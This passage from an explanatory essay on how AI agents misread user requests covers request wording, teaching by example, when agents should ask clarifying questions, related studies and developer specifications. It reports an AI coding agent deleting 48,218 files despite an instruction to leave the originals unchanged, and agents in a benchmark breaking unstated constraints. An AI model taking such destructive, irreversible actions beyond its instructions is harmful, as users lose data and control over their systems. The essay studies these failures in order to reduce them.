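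All this took 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. The account comes from the developer's now-deleted Reddit post, and Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss.

Claude Code was wrong about the file system, but nothing in this account suggests that it misread the request. The developer had stated the constraint, and deleting an old mirror is a reasonable way to start building a new one. If the agent had asked "May I delete the old mirror?", the developer would probably have agreed.

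The mistake looks more familiar in the instructions that the agent gave its own script. "Delete everything in this folder" needed an exception for junctions. Claude Code was much like someone replaying a macro, relying on a tool that executed its steps literally when those steps no longer did what they seemed to do.

According to Cross, these accidents and the PocketOS case consistently show that words such as "copy" or "test environment" do not reliably translate into safe operations on files. That describes the mirror well but may not describe Baude's accident, since the reports leave the cause open and the request did not depend on any such word.

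### How misunderstandings arise, grow and come to light

The eight kinds describe how a procedure differs from the one the user wanted, but not how the difference came about. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026) classifies misunderstandings by their causes and effects. Its taxonomy draws on nine fields, including linguistics, psychology and communication engineering, and contains eleven mechanisms. Eight mainly generate a misunderstanding, two mainly amplify an existing one, and one governs whether anybody detects and repairs it. The table applies the eleven mechanisms to the invoices.

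| Mechanism | Main role | How it might affect the invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Intent underspecification | Generates | The user has not decided what counts as old |
| Common-ground overestimation | Generates | The user assumes the agent knows that "old" means paid in this office |
| Perspective-taking failure | Generates | The user knows the agent has two archive folders to choose from but writes "the archive" anyway |
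| Encoding ambiguity | Generates | The word "old" allows several readings |
| Referential misalignment | Generates | The user and the agent take "the archive" to be different folders |
| Presupposition mismatch | Generates | The request takes for granted an archive that does not exist |
| Pragmatic inference failure | Generates | The agent infers that the user wants to save space and compresses the files |
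| Illocutionary force mismatch | Generates | The user remarks that the old invoices belong in the archive, and the agent takes this as an order |
| Channel and medium distortion | Amplifies | The chat window cuts off the list of moved files |
| Attributional distortion | Amplifies | The user decides that the agent is careless and stops explaining |
| Repair failure | Governs detection and repair | Nobody notices or corrects the mistake |

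Only "wrong referent" has a close counterpart here, referential misalignment. Abbaschian cites a 2026 analysis of about 13,000 expressions from conversations between two people whose maps differed slightly. The speakers could seem to agree while meaning different landmarks, particularly when one map showed more copies of a landmark than the other. A language model helped annotate the conversations, so Abbaschian treats the result as suggestive. A user who knows of one archive folder and an agent that finds two are in a similar position.

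The other kinds can each have several causes. If an agent archives a disputed invoice, the user may have assumed that the agent knew about the dispute, or may not have thought about disputed invoices. A fuller request would have prevented the mistake in the first case. In the second, the user had not decided what to do with disputed invoices, so the agent would have had to raise the question.

Abbaschian illustrates how misunderstandings grow with an invented chain of messages. A head of state asks an AI assistant to write to the defence ministry, without saying whether the ministry should prepare for an action or carry it out. The assistant picks the more consequential reading. The ministry's assistant reads the letter as a directive, and the minister takes the lack of hedging in its summary as a sign of urgency. Each misunderstanding is ordinary, but nobody along the way gets a chance to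 correct it. The taxonomy itself covers only exchanges between two parties and leaves longer chains for later work.

People talking to each other catch many misunderstandings early. In a survey of twelve languages that Abbaschian cites, someone stopped to sort out a problem of speaking, hearing or understanding about once every 1.4 minutes. In a 2016 experiment by Corti and Gillespie, people did this less often when they knew a computer had generated the words they were answering. That experiment predates today's language models, and people may have become more willing to correct computers since then.

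Abbaschian synthesises the taxonomy from earlier research and applies it to nine dialogues, so it doesn't show designers which mechanisms are most common in work with agents. Abbaschian also underrates agents, writing that an AI agent in such a chain has "no capacity to notice its own misreading". But in nearly every run, Claude Code noticed that its instruction file was out of date. It also reported the deleted files to the developer itself ("Craig, stop and read this. I broke something."), although the script had already finished by then.

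## Word the request so that it rules out wrong readings

Users can prevent many of these misreadings by adding a few words to the request. Suppose the user with 240 invoices means the ones dated before this year. In place of "move the old invoices to the archive", they could write:

"Move the invoices dated before this year from my Invoices folder to my own Archive folder, so I can find current ones quickly. Do it once, for the whole folder. Leave out any that a customer is disputing. Keep the links in the accounts spreadsheet working, and don't delete anything."

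That makes 48 words instead of 7. The table shows what the 41 extra words achieve.

| Addition | What it specifies | Extra words | Misreading it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dated before this year" for "old" | Exact term | 3 | Moving the paid invoices, or those untouched for a year |
| "my own Archive folder" for "the archive" | Exact term | 2 | Using the archive on the shared drive |
| "from my Invoices folder" | Scope | 4 | Also clearing out the folder next door |
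| "so that I can find current ones quickly" | Purpose | 8 | Compressing the files to save space |
| "Do it once, for the whole folder" | Stopping point | 7 | Stopping after 100 files, or repeating the job every month |
| "Leave out any that a customer is disputing" | Exception | 8 | Archiving a disputed invoice |
| "Keep the accounts spreadsheet's links working and delete nothing" | What must stay unchanged | 9 | Breaking the links, or deleting duplicates |

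Exact terms rule out the most wrong readings per word. Three extra words remove the ambiguity for all 63 files on which the readings of "old" differed, and two more keep 180 files out of the wrong folder. "Delete nothing" is nearly as useful for its length, since it rules out the mistake that is hardest to undo.

Stating the purpose takes eight words and rules out few readings for certain, but it is the only addition that helps in cases the user did not foresee. If the agent finds an invoice from last December for a job that is still running, the purpose gives it a reason to mention the file before moving it. A purpose can also point to a different reading of "old", since someone who wants to see who still owes them money probably means the paid invoices.

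Even the longer request can be misread. The agent could take "dated" to mean the file's timestamp instead of the date printed on the invoice. Clear wording also doesn't guarantee that an agent will comply. The developer who lost 48,218 files had told Claude Code to leave the originals unchanged.

### What missing details cost research agents

In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured how much such details help deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. They first collected queries from three junior researchers, who spent two weeks asking one of these agents about their own work and rewording any query that got an unsatisfactory answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the final query included information missing from the first. Of those 176 first queries, 45% lacked scope, such as a period or a population, 37% lacked a precise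 term, and 33% lacked a preference, such as criteria for a comparison.

Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of detail from questions in three existing benchmarks and gave both versions to three agents. A language model scored each answer by how well it met the needs expressed in the full question. These are the average scores, out of 100, on ResearchQA, the largest of the three sets:

| Agent | Full question | Preferences removed | Scope removed | Terms made vague | All three |
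|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 79.1 | 69.4 | 61.5 | 56.5 | 29.4 |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 61.0 | 49.6 | 46.6 | 44.9 | 21.5 |
| Tongyi-DR | 84.0 | 76.3 | 68.1 | 62.4 | 33.4 |

The columns are not strictly comparable, because researchers can remove a detail only from questions that contain it, and only 27 of these questions contained preferences. On the other two benchmarks, removing a single kind of detail usually hurt performance less. Preferences generally mattered least, so a user with little time should state the scope and use the exact term.

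A detail is worth adding to a request only if the agent would otherwise guess wrong. DR Tulu scored 83 on a question about using an inhaled drug to treat bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When Wen and colleagues removed the mention of the tonsillectomy, the agent wrote mainly about patients who cough up blood, and its score fell to 42. Removing "moderate-to-severe" from a question about eczema made no difference, because the agent covered severe cases anyway.

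The problem is less severe in everyday use than the last column suggests. Only 21% of the researchers' incomplete first queries lacked more than one kind of detail, and some of the stripped questions are so vague that no expert could have guessed the original. The bigger concern for users is that the agents' citations supported their claims about as often as before, so checking the sources would not reveal that a report had answered a different question.

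The agents rarely pointed out that details were missing. The next table shows what they did when all three kinds were missing, with the range across the three benchmarks.

| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption and went on | Noticed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2–1.0% | 12.6–51.0% | 48.0–87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 12.6–18.1% | 7.6–32.6% | 54.7–74.3% |
| Tongyi-DR | 0.5–2.0% | 6.0–18.0% | 80.0–92.8% |

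When only the scope was missing, no agent asked in more than 1.7% of runs. In three of the four conditions, answers that stated an assumption lost more quality than answers in which the agent had noticed nothing. Wen and colleagues suggest this may be because agents mainly notice the more serious gaps. Two of these agents run on small models, and OpenAI has since released stronger models than GPT-5.4, so the percentages may not hold for the best current agents.

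### Choose examples that separate the readings

A well-chosen example can rule out wrong readings as well as an exact term can. Suppose the user shows the agent what "old" means by dragging files into the archive. If they pick three of their 180 files at random, there is a 58% chance that those files rule out neither of the wrong readings. A single unpaid invoice from last year that someone opened last week would rule out both. Only four files in the folder fit that description, so the user has to look for one.

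Examples should vary in everything that doesn't matter. If the three example files are all for one client, "everything for this client" fits them as well as "everything from before this year". Examples should also include borderline cases, which people find hard to think of. In *Toward Symbiotic Human-AI Interaction Focusing on Programming by Example* (University of Maryland dissertation, 2017), Lee asked people to teach a system to keep the numbers that are not divisible by 4. The example they started from turned 1, 4, 5 into 1, 5, which also fits "not divisible by 2". Adding 2 to the examples rules out that reading, because 2 is divisible by 2 but not by 4. Eight participants needed several attempts to find such a case, and three of them gave up.

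Negative examples show the agent what to leave alone. However many files the user drags into the archive, the agent could still read the request as "move everything", and only an example of a file that must stay can rule that out. The best example here is one of the six invoices that are paid and untouched for a year but dated this year. Marking it "leave this here" rules out both wrong readings.

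Psychologists have found that people can infer a lot from one negative example. If they hear that Mozart's music produces a certain kind of brain wave and Metallica's doesn't, they become more confident that Bach's does. How far people generalize depends on whether they think someone chose the examples to make a point.

Older tools differed in how they collected negative examples. In Gamut, a late-1990s system for building games by demonstration, users pressed "Do Something" to demonstrate what should happen and "Stop That" when the game did something it should not. InferenceBear required users to label negative examples, and they had trouble understanding what they were supposed to do. Labelling was probably harder because it requires some idea of how the system learns, whereas anyone might say "Stop That" on seeing a mistake. Nobody seems to have compared the two designs directly.

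Gamut also let users highlight the objects that mattered. Richard McDaniel, who designed it, explains in *Demonstrating the Hidden Features That Make an Application Work* that highlighting objects narrows the system's search to behaviours that involve them. Cima, a system that learned text patterns, also let users mark what to ignore. A user can tell an agent both what matters and what to ignore with a short remark such as "I'm moving these because of the date. The client doesn't matter."

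### Seven mistakes in teaching by example

Lee's online study had six tutorials followed by five main tasks, such as sorting numbers and filtering words by length. Participants typed inputs and outputs into a table and added rows for the steps in between. Of the 161 people who started, 30 finished, most of whom had little or no programming knowledge. Those 30 solved 91.1% of the tutorials but only 66.7% of the main tasks, which combined the same skills.

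Lee sorted their mistakes into seven types. "Unresolved" means that the mistake was still there when the participant gave up on the task.

| Mistake | Times | Unresolved | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing step | 92 | 30 | Marking which words are long enough without first listing their lengths |
| Ambiguous examples | 29 | 11 | Showing a sort with only two numbers, which also fits reversing them |
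| Inconsistent or unsupported values | 28 | 8 | Typing "FTFT" without commas |
| Unnecessary step | 15 | 5 | Adding a row that contains only the number 4 |
| Formula instead of a value | 11 | 7 | Typing "Input+1" |
| Wrong program overall | 3 | 2 | Teaching the wrong arithmetic |
| Empty cell | 2 | 0 | Leaving the last column blank |

(Lee gives the total as 246, but the seven types add up to 180.)

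Half the listed mistakes were missing steps. Today's agents would prevent most of those, because they can break down a task like this themselves. But even a capable agent can't resolve an ambiguous example on its own. If someone turned "1, -1" into "-1, 1", they could have wanted the numbers sorted or reversed.

Specific advice, such as a hint that filtering needs an extra row, seemed to help in this study. Participants who received it solved 93% of one task, compared with 27% for those who only saw how many programs fitted their examples. But a follow-up with 133 people found no significant effect of feedback on how many tasks they solved, so it's unclear how much a tool can teach people to give better examples.

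The people who typed "Input+1" had understood the task perfectly well. They were trying to describe it to a system that accepted only examples.

### Combine a demonstration with words

An example contains details that people forget to describe, and a description can explain which of those details matter. Manshadi, Gildea and Allen built a text-editing system in 2013 that accepted a description along with one or more examples. It found the right program much more often, and much faster, than it did from the examples alone.

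In *SUGILITE*, Li, Azaria and Myers describe an Android assistant that lets the user demonstrate any spoken command it can't yet carry out. Suppose someone says "order a cappuccino" and then taps through a coffee shop's app, including a button labelled "Cappuccino". A macro recorder would only repeat that order, but because the word on the button is also in the command, SUGILITE can infer that the drink may change next time. It takes the alternatives from the app's menu.

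Its successors relied more on words. One asked users to explain what they had tapped, since a tap on the top flight in a list could mean the first, the cheapest or the earliest. Another, PUMICE, had users describe the whole task before demonstrating anything. If they said "if it's hot, order an iced coffee", PUMICE would ask what counted as hot, and they could answer in words or by pointing to the temperature in a weather app. It would have asked the same sort of question about "old". According to *Interactive Task and Concept Learning from Natural Language Instructions and GUI Demonstrations* (2019), people with little or no programming experience could use PUMICE to automate four realistic tasks, though this was a laboratory test with only ten participants.

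Commercial agents now learn from recordings too, turning one demonstration into a "skill", a file of written instructions that the agent consults for similar tasks. OpenAI's *Record & Replay* advises users to say before recording what the goal is and which inputs will vary, to stop recording before any unrelated tidying up, and to add hidden preferences such as naming conventions afterwards. Anthropic's *How to create custom skills* recommends talking during the recording, because the screen doesn't show why someone skips a step or how they choose between two options. Users can correct the written skill in both products.

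The older problem of generalisation therefore now arises when the skill is written. *Work2Skill* (2026) tested how well this works with 350 recorded demonstrations of computer tasks. An agent reviewed each recording, going back to the video where a click was unclear, and wrote a skill that replaced particular names and values with general descriptions. It also wrote selection rules, stopping conditions and ways to check the result.

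To see whether the skills generalised, the researchers changed 64 of the tasks. A flight booking, for example, got a new destination, date and seat preference. The table shows the average scores, out of 100, on the changed tasks.

| Model | Without a skill | With a skill from the original task |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 83.3 | 87.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.5 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 42.9 | 51.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27.8 | 36.3 |

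These gains are almost as large as those on the original tasks, so the skills contained more than a list of clicks. The way an agent writes up a recording matters a great deal, since two rival methods started from the same demonstrations but produced instructions that slightly lowered Opus 4.8's score on the changed tasks. Even with a skill, Opus 4.8 fully completed only 54.7% of the changed tasks, and each used the same application as the original. The task instructions also stated what had changed, so the test shows that agents can reuse a procedure with new values, but not that they can work out from a recording which values the user meant to vary.

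A recording also has the limit that it shows how someone attempts a task but doesn't specify which end result is correct. *LegacyWorld* (2026), a benchmark of work in older business software, specifies the correct result in a written contract separate from its recordings. A user who records themselves archiving three invoices should likewise write down what the folder should look like at the end.

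### Learn the wording from the system's own restatement

People often don't know how to word a request so that a system understands it as they mean it. *What It Wants Me To Say* (Liu, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023) proposes a remedy called grounded abstraction matching. The system turns a request into code, then translates that code back into plain steps that the user can edit and submit as a new request. The steps are "grounded" because fixed rules derive them from the code, so they describe what the program does.

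They built this into Excel, using Codex, at that time the name of an OpenAI model that wrote code. One task was to count how many Super Bowls New Orleans had won. The system sometimes looked for the city in the wrong column and restated the request as three steps:

1. Select rows where column Host City is New Orleans.
2. Select column Winner.
3. Count.

From the restatement, a user could see at once that the query counted games played in New Orleans, whoever won them. The number alone would have looked plausible. One participant fixed the query by replacing the first step with "select rows where column Winner is New Orleans Saints".

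The study compared 12 people who saw such restatements with 12 who got general advice on phrasing requests. Everyone finished all three tasks. The group with restatements took longer on average (33 minutes compared with 28) and needed more attempts on each task, but none of these differences was statistically significant. When an answer was wrong, people who saw restatements were more likely to recognise that it was partly correct and build on it (19 times, compared with 7 in the other group). In interviews, they also reported more trust and a better sense of what to type. Liu and colleagues used tables of only 20 to 30 rows, where people can check answers by eye, so restatements may be more useful on larger tables.

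Current models accept far more varied wording than Codex did, so users have less need for a special vocabulary, but they still need to know which reading the agent has chosen. The skills that agents write from recordings help with this, because they put the agent's reading into words that the user can edit and reuse. *UI-Mate* (2026), an agent that learns workflows from one demonstration, stores the user's corrections separately so that the model cannot overwrite them. But a language model writes these descriptions, and no fixed rule ties them to what the agent will do. An agent could write "invoices dated before this year" and then sort by the date on the file.

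### When a short request is the better bargain

If users have to spell out every exception, they might as well move the files themselves. Alan Blackwell, a computer scientist at Cambridge, made this objection precise in 2002 with the attention investment model. In this model, automating a task takes attention now and may save attention later, but the automation may fail and waste the effort. People automate when they expect to save more attention than they put in, and their estimates can be wrong.

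The same reasoning applies to each added phrase. Suppose the 41 extra words take two minutes to think up and type, and a misreading takes thirty minutes to sort out. The longer request then saves time only if it lowers the chance of a misreading by more than 2/30, or about 7 percentage points. If the user saves it as a monthly instruction and each of twelve runs carries the same risk, a reduction of about half a point per run is enough. This is why Anthropic recommends writing a skill for tasks that come up repeatedly. Even for a single run, the five extra words that make "old" and "the archive" exact are almost certainly worth adding, because they take seconds to type. The clause about disputed invoices may not be worth adding if disputes are rare and the user would soon notice a missing file.

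Users often make such calculations. In Liu and colleagues' study, people had to choose after each wrong answer between adjusting the request and starting again, which was more work on longer tasks. In one of Lee's earlier experiments, participants were consistently faster with examples on multi-step problems, but not on single-step ones. One participant asked, "Why should I type correct outcomes when I can program it easily?"

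A short request is better when the user will see the result at once and can easily undo it. Someone who asks for a table sorted by date can just say "no, newest first". A short request is also better when the user intends the usual meaning, or when the agent can look up the missing detail, such as the current year. It is more useful to explain whatever is peculiar to the user, such as an office habit of calling paid invoices "old".

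Spending longer on the wording of a request is more worthwhile when a mistake would be permanent or the result is too large to check. Adding a few words about the scope of a thirty-page report takes far less time than reading it. But even a careful user can't include a detail they don't know is missing. The researchers in Wen and colleagues' study often learned what their first query lacked only by reading the wrong answer.

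## Decide whether to ask, and what to ask

An agent can sometimes avoid that wrong answer by asking a question before it starts. But asking about every possible ambiguity would take longer than doing the work by hand, so the agent needs a way to judge which questions are worth the interruption.

### When a question is worth its cost

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes one rule for deciding whether to ask, used by LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's e-mail program Outlook. Whenever the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on the estimate, it filled in an appointment, asked whether the user wanted one, or did nothing.

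Horvitz assigned each possible outcome a utility between 0 and 1 and had LookOut pick the option with the highest expected utility. If p is the probability that the user wants an appointment, the expected utility of acting is

p × (utility of acting when they want it) + (1 − p) × (utility of acting when they don't)

The other two options have formulas of the same form. The utilities in this table are invented for illustration.

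| LookOut's choice | User wants an appointment | User doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in the appointment | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Ask first | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 |

With these numbers, acting and asking are equally good when p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.9p + 0.8(1 − p), which gives p = 86%. Asking and doing nothing are equally good at p = 29%. LookOut should therefore do nothing below 29%, ask between 29% and 86%, and act above 86%. These thresholds depend on the circumstances. If the user is concentrating on something else, an unwanted calendar window is more annoying, so its value falls below 0.2 and LookOut has to be more certain before it acts.

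Someone who has just typed "move the old invoices to the archive" clearly wants something done, so the agent only has to choose between acting and asking. Suppose that a wrong reading costs the user L minutes, and that a question costs q minutes and always reveals the right reading. If the leading reading has a probability p of being right, acting on it costs (1 − p)L minutes on average. The agent should ask when

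(1 − p)L > q

Suppose the agent has a 90% chance of having read the request correctly (p = 0.9) and asking a question takes half a minute (q = 0.5). If a misreading takes 20 minutes to sort out (L = 20), acting without asking loses 2 minutes on average, so the agent should ask. If an undo button cuts L to 2 minutes, acting loses only 0.2 minutes on average, so the agent should go ahead. The two options break even when a misreading takes 5 minutes to sort out.

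An undo button only helps if the user notices the mistake, though. Suppose the user catches half of all misreadings at once and undoes each in 2 minutes, but finds the other half weeks later and loses 20 minutes to each. L then averages 11 minutes, the expected loss from acting is 1.1 minutes, and the agent should ask after all.

The rule also depends on a good estimate of p. When L is 20, an agent that is 99% sure but right only 90% of the time will expect acting to lose the user an average of 0.2 minutes. It will skip the question, although asking would have saved 1.5 minutes on average. Language models could easily make this mistake if the user means something unusual by "old".

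A question can also be much more disruptive at some times than at others. If the user went to lunch after sending the request, an agent that stops to ask may lose an hour. Horvitz timed several people and found that they looked at longer messages for longer before scheduling anything, so LookOut was designed to delay its offers accordingly. In the version of LookOut with an animated character, the character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared if nobody answered its question.

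An agent can also do part of the job while it waits for an answer. When LookOut couldn't work out which day a message referred to, it displayed the whole week and left the choice to the user. Horvitz recommended doing less but doing it correctly when the user's goal is uncertain. With the invoices, the agent could archive the 150 files that belong in the archive under all three readings and ask only about the 63 that belong there under some readings but not others. If one of the three readings is right, the user will come back from lunch to a job that is mostly done, without mistakes.

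### Ask about a file on which the readings disagree

"What do you mean by 'old'?" is a poor question because the user may reply "the ones we've finished with," and the agent will have learned nothing. Programming-by-example tools can ask a more concrete question. They run the remaining interpretations on the user's own data, look for a case where the results differ, and ask what should happen to it.

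In the invoice folder, the agent could show the user one of the 21 files that it would move only under B, the paid reading, and ask, "Should this invoice go to the archive? It's paid, but it has this year's date and someone opened it last week." A yes leaves only B. A no leaves A and C, and the agent can separate those with an "A only" file, such as an unpaid invoice from last year that someone opened recently. If the three readings are equally likely, the average number of questions is

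(1/3 × 1) + (2/3 × 2) = 1.7

Asking about a file picked at random would usually waste the question. The readings agree on 177 of the 240 files, so there is a 74% chance that the answer would not rule out any reading.

When some readings are likelier than others, it matters which file comes first. Tiwari, Radhakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Information-theoretic User Interaction*, recommend asking about the input whose correct output the system is least sure of. They measure this uncertainty as entropy. For a yes-or-no question where the chance of a yes is y, the entropy in bits is

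−y log₂ y − (1 − y) log₂(1 − y)

It is highest, at 1 bit, when yes and no are equally likely, and zero when the system already knows the answer. Tiwari and colleagues show that the answer to a question reduces uncertainty about the user's program by exactly this amount on average. Suppose the agent gives A a probability of 80%, B 15% and C 5%. The table compares three possible first questions.

| File in the first question | Entropy of the answer | Average number of questions needed |
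|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.72 bits | 1.20 |
| B only | 0.61 bits | 1.85 |
| C only | 0.29 bits | 1.95 |

The "A only" file is best because a yes, which is likely, settles the matter at once.

Finding the plan that needs the fewest questions in the worst case is NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast method for large problems. Tiwari and colleagues therefore choose one question at a time. Their tool also can't evaluate every program that fits the examples, so it uses a sample. It stops asking once its uncertainty falls below a set level. They note that it is difficult to avoid both asking when the program is already right and failing to ask when it is still wrong.

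A distinguishing case can mislead if the user answers for some other reason. They might say no to the paid invoice because its customer is disputing it, and the agent would wrongly rule out B. The agent could avoid this with a multiple-choice question: "Do you mean the ones dated before this year, the paid ones, or the ones nobody has opened for a year?" One answer then settles all three readings, but only if the user's meaning is on the list. If the agent shows a file and says why that file is in doubt, as in the example above, the user can correct both the answer and the reason.

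### A test of questions with 29 people

Mayer and colleagues tested whether such questions help people in practice. They built FlashProg, a tool for extracting data from documents. The user highlights a few examples of what they want, and FlashProg writes a program that highlights the rest. The researchers added two ways to find and correct a misreading:

- The program viewer described the chosen program in English. Users could click on part of the description to see up to five alternatives, with a count of how many highlights each would add or remove.
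- The question pane replaced parts of the program with alternatives, ran the resulting programs on the user's document, and found the first place where the results differed. It then asked the user what to highlight there. Someone extracting authors from a bibliography might have to choose between "D. Richards", "C. D. Richards" and nothing.

Each answer became a new example, and FlashProg learned a new program from it. In the study, this never took more than five rounds for any one type of data. The question pane drew on only the ten highest-ranked alternatives for each part of the program, so the right answer could be missing from the choices. In that case, the user could still highlight an example by hand.

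In three tasks, the 29 participants extracted data from a list of bank addresses, a page of Amazon search results for "chair" and a log from a bioinformatics experiment. They did one task with the basic interface, one with the program viewer added and one with the question pane added. The researchers rotated the interfaces among the tasks, then checked 31 values they had chosen in advance because people were likely to get them wrong.

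| Measure | Program viewer | Question pane |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer errors than with the basic interface | p = 0.06 | p = 0.01 |
| Difference in time from the basic interface | Not significant | Not significant |
| Participants who used it when they could | 13 (45%) | 27 (93%) |
| Average usefulness rating, from 1 to 7 | 4.2 | 5.4 |

Mayer and colleagues call both reductions in errors significant, but only the one for the question pane meets the usual threshold of 0.05. The difference between the two interfaces was not significant, so the study shows that people are more willing to answer questions than to use a program viewer, but not that questions prevent more errors. FlashProg automatically opened whichever pane was available, and all but one of the participants had programming experience, yet more than half ignored the program viewer. Of the 13 who used it, 9 did not report trying the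 alternatives. The researchers suspect that the viewer may have reduced errors simply because people looked at the screen for longer.

The study has several weaknesses. More than 50 other people quit before finishing the last task. The error counts include the tasks these dropouts finished, but the ratings come only from people who stayed to the end, who may have liked the tool more. Participants worked unsupervised and could take breaks, so the times are unreliable. The 31 checks could also miss errors elsewhere in a document. Although people were somewhat more confident in their results after using the question pane (p = 0.07), they were no more willing to trust the program on new files. That caution was sensible, because the questions covered only differences that showed up in the document they had.

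### Agents seldom ask about constraints

FlashProg could find its questions by comparing programs it had stored. A language-model agent has to notice for itself that something is missing, and recent tests suggest it notices some gaps much more often than others.

In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks. One version was complete. In the others, the goal (the result the user wants), the context (which inputs to use and how) or the constraints (what the agent must not do) was ambiguous or missing. They ran every version with five models and four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work), for a total of 20,160 runs. A run succeeded if the agent finished the task and broke none of the complete version's constraints, including any that the researchers had removed from the request.

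Nobody answered the agents' questions. To estimate how often agents would have succeeded with answers, the researchers replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked a question with the average result for the same model and harness on the complete request. The table gives success rates in percent. With complete requests, agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs.

| Problem with the request | Success without answers | Estimated success with answers | Gain in points |
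|---|---|---|---|
| Goal missing | 12.5 | 36.6 | 24.1 |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.0 | 31.6 | 6.6 |
| Context missing | 19.4 | 29.1 | 9.6 |
| Context ambiguous | 27.8 | 34.4 | 6.6 |
| Constraints missing | 0.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 33.7 | 36.8 | 3.1 |

The gains for constraints were small because the agents hardly ever asked about them, not because such questions don't help. No run with missing constraints succeeded, so the whole gain of 3.2 points comes from runs in which an agent asked. If those tasks were about as hard as the rest, agents asked in only about 4% of runs (3.2 divided by 76.5), and asking every time would have raised their success to 76.5%.

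A missing goal is easier for an agent to notice than a missing constraint, because the agent can't get far without a goal but can keep working without the constraint. When a constraint was missing, agents finished 77.5% of the tasks, slightly more than with complete requests, and broke a constraint every time. Counting this against the agent seems fair even though nobody stated the rule, because the user would be just as unhappy with the result. These findings support putting constraints such as "don't delete anything" in the request instead of relying on the agent to ask.

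The estimates assume that users answer fully and that agents then work as well as if they had known everything from the start, so real gains would probably be smaller. The estimates also depend heavily on the harness. The models asked in 26.6% of the runs with incomplete requests when they used a harness called NullClaw, but in only 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three. A company can therefore change how often its agent asks without changing the model.

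### Training models to ask better questions

Researchers can also train a model to judge when a question will help. The CLEAT training method has the model continue the same conversation with and without a particular question, and measures the question's value as the difference between the average results. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, argue that this is a better guide than how much the answer would reveal about the user. Suppose an agent has to choose between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking when the user needs to arrive would help the agent choose, but asking which airline they prefer wouldn't, even if the answer revealed a lot about them.

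The entropy rule has the same problem if an agent applies it to everything it doesn't know about a user. The rule works for the invoices because every question is about a file that the agent must either move or leave.

The value of a question also depends on what the model can do with the answer. In one test, a simulated user hinted at an airline preference by asking for "the same airline logo on every plane". The untrained model copied the phrase into a search, which failed. After training, the model understood the hint and picked a suitable itinerary.

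The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and tested it on IN3, a set of instructions, some of which lack important details. The trained model asked a question for 85.6% of the incomplete instructions. A model could reach 100% by always asking, so they also measured how often it correctly asked about incomplete instructions and proceeded with complete ones. The trained model was right 83.95% of the time, compared with 65.74% before training and 77.47% for the best rival method.

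Noticing that something is missing is easier than finding out everything that matters. On another benchmark, which removes information from questions, the trained model obtained all the missing points in only 34.87% of tasks. Another language model played the users in these tests, so the results don't show how real people would react to clarifying questions.

Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) tested their method on people in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid up to 15 details from each, and trained the model Qwen3-8B to recover them by questioning a simulated user. When the model could ask one question per hidden detail, it recovered 27.7% of the details before training and 78.2% after. When it couldn't ask anything, it recovered about 14% both before and after, so it had learned to ask better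 questions, not just to guess better.

The researchers then had 76 people try to recreate photographs with an image generator. Each person did six rounds, three with the trained model and three with the untrained one. In each round, they wrote a description and then answered up to 15 questions from the model, stopping when they liked.

| Average per round | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
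| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Time in seconds | 534 | 440 |

The images made with the trained model were also closer to the photographs. People answered fewer questions and finished sooner, but they read and wrote more words because each question covered more. The number of questions is therefore a poor measure of how much work an agent makes for its user.

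In these rounds the user decided when to stop the questions. When the trained models decided instead, in tests with simulated users, the models tended to stop too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer details than when they had to ask one question per hidden detail. The participants also had the photograph in front of them throughout, whereas someone who asks an agent to tidy a folder may not have decided what they want and may find even a good question hard to answer.

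### What developers tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published long documents on how their models should behave, and both documents cover this decision.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) tells Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. A user who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, so offering only one could be too literal. A user who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its content changed. The constitution also tells Claude to consider the goal behind a request and the user's unstated standards, such as staying in the same programming language. Claude should not assume too much about what a user "really" wants, and should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

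Waiting for a person during a long task can waste a lot of time. The constitution suggests that Claude find a way to ask someone and keep working in the meantime, or make choices that are clear and easy to reverse. It advises special caution just before a destructive action, when a pause is most likely to be worthwhile. This advice is close to Horvitz's rule. Reversible choices reduce L, working in the meantime reduces q, and a destructive action makes L large.

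The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives an example of a misunderstood task in which the user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. To avoid such mistakes, the assistant should work out which of its actions are "sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and goals" and ask questions as appropriate. This test is useful because it applies to actions and not just words. In a request to archive old files, "old" may be ambiguous, but its exact meaning doesn't affect the 150 files that would be archived under every reading.

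OpenAI also expects agents to fill in the details of an underspecified instruction while carefully controlling side effects in the real world, according to *Our approach to the Model Spec*. Stating assumptions and asking clarifying questions is only a guideline in an earlier version of the spec, whose headings the blogger thezvi lists in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. OpenAI says users and developers can override guidelines, so a company that builds a product on one of these models may tell it to ask more often or not at all.

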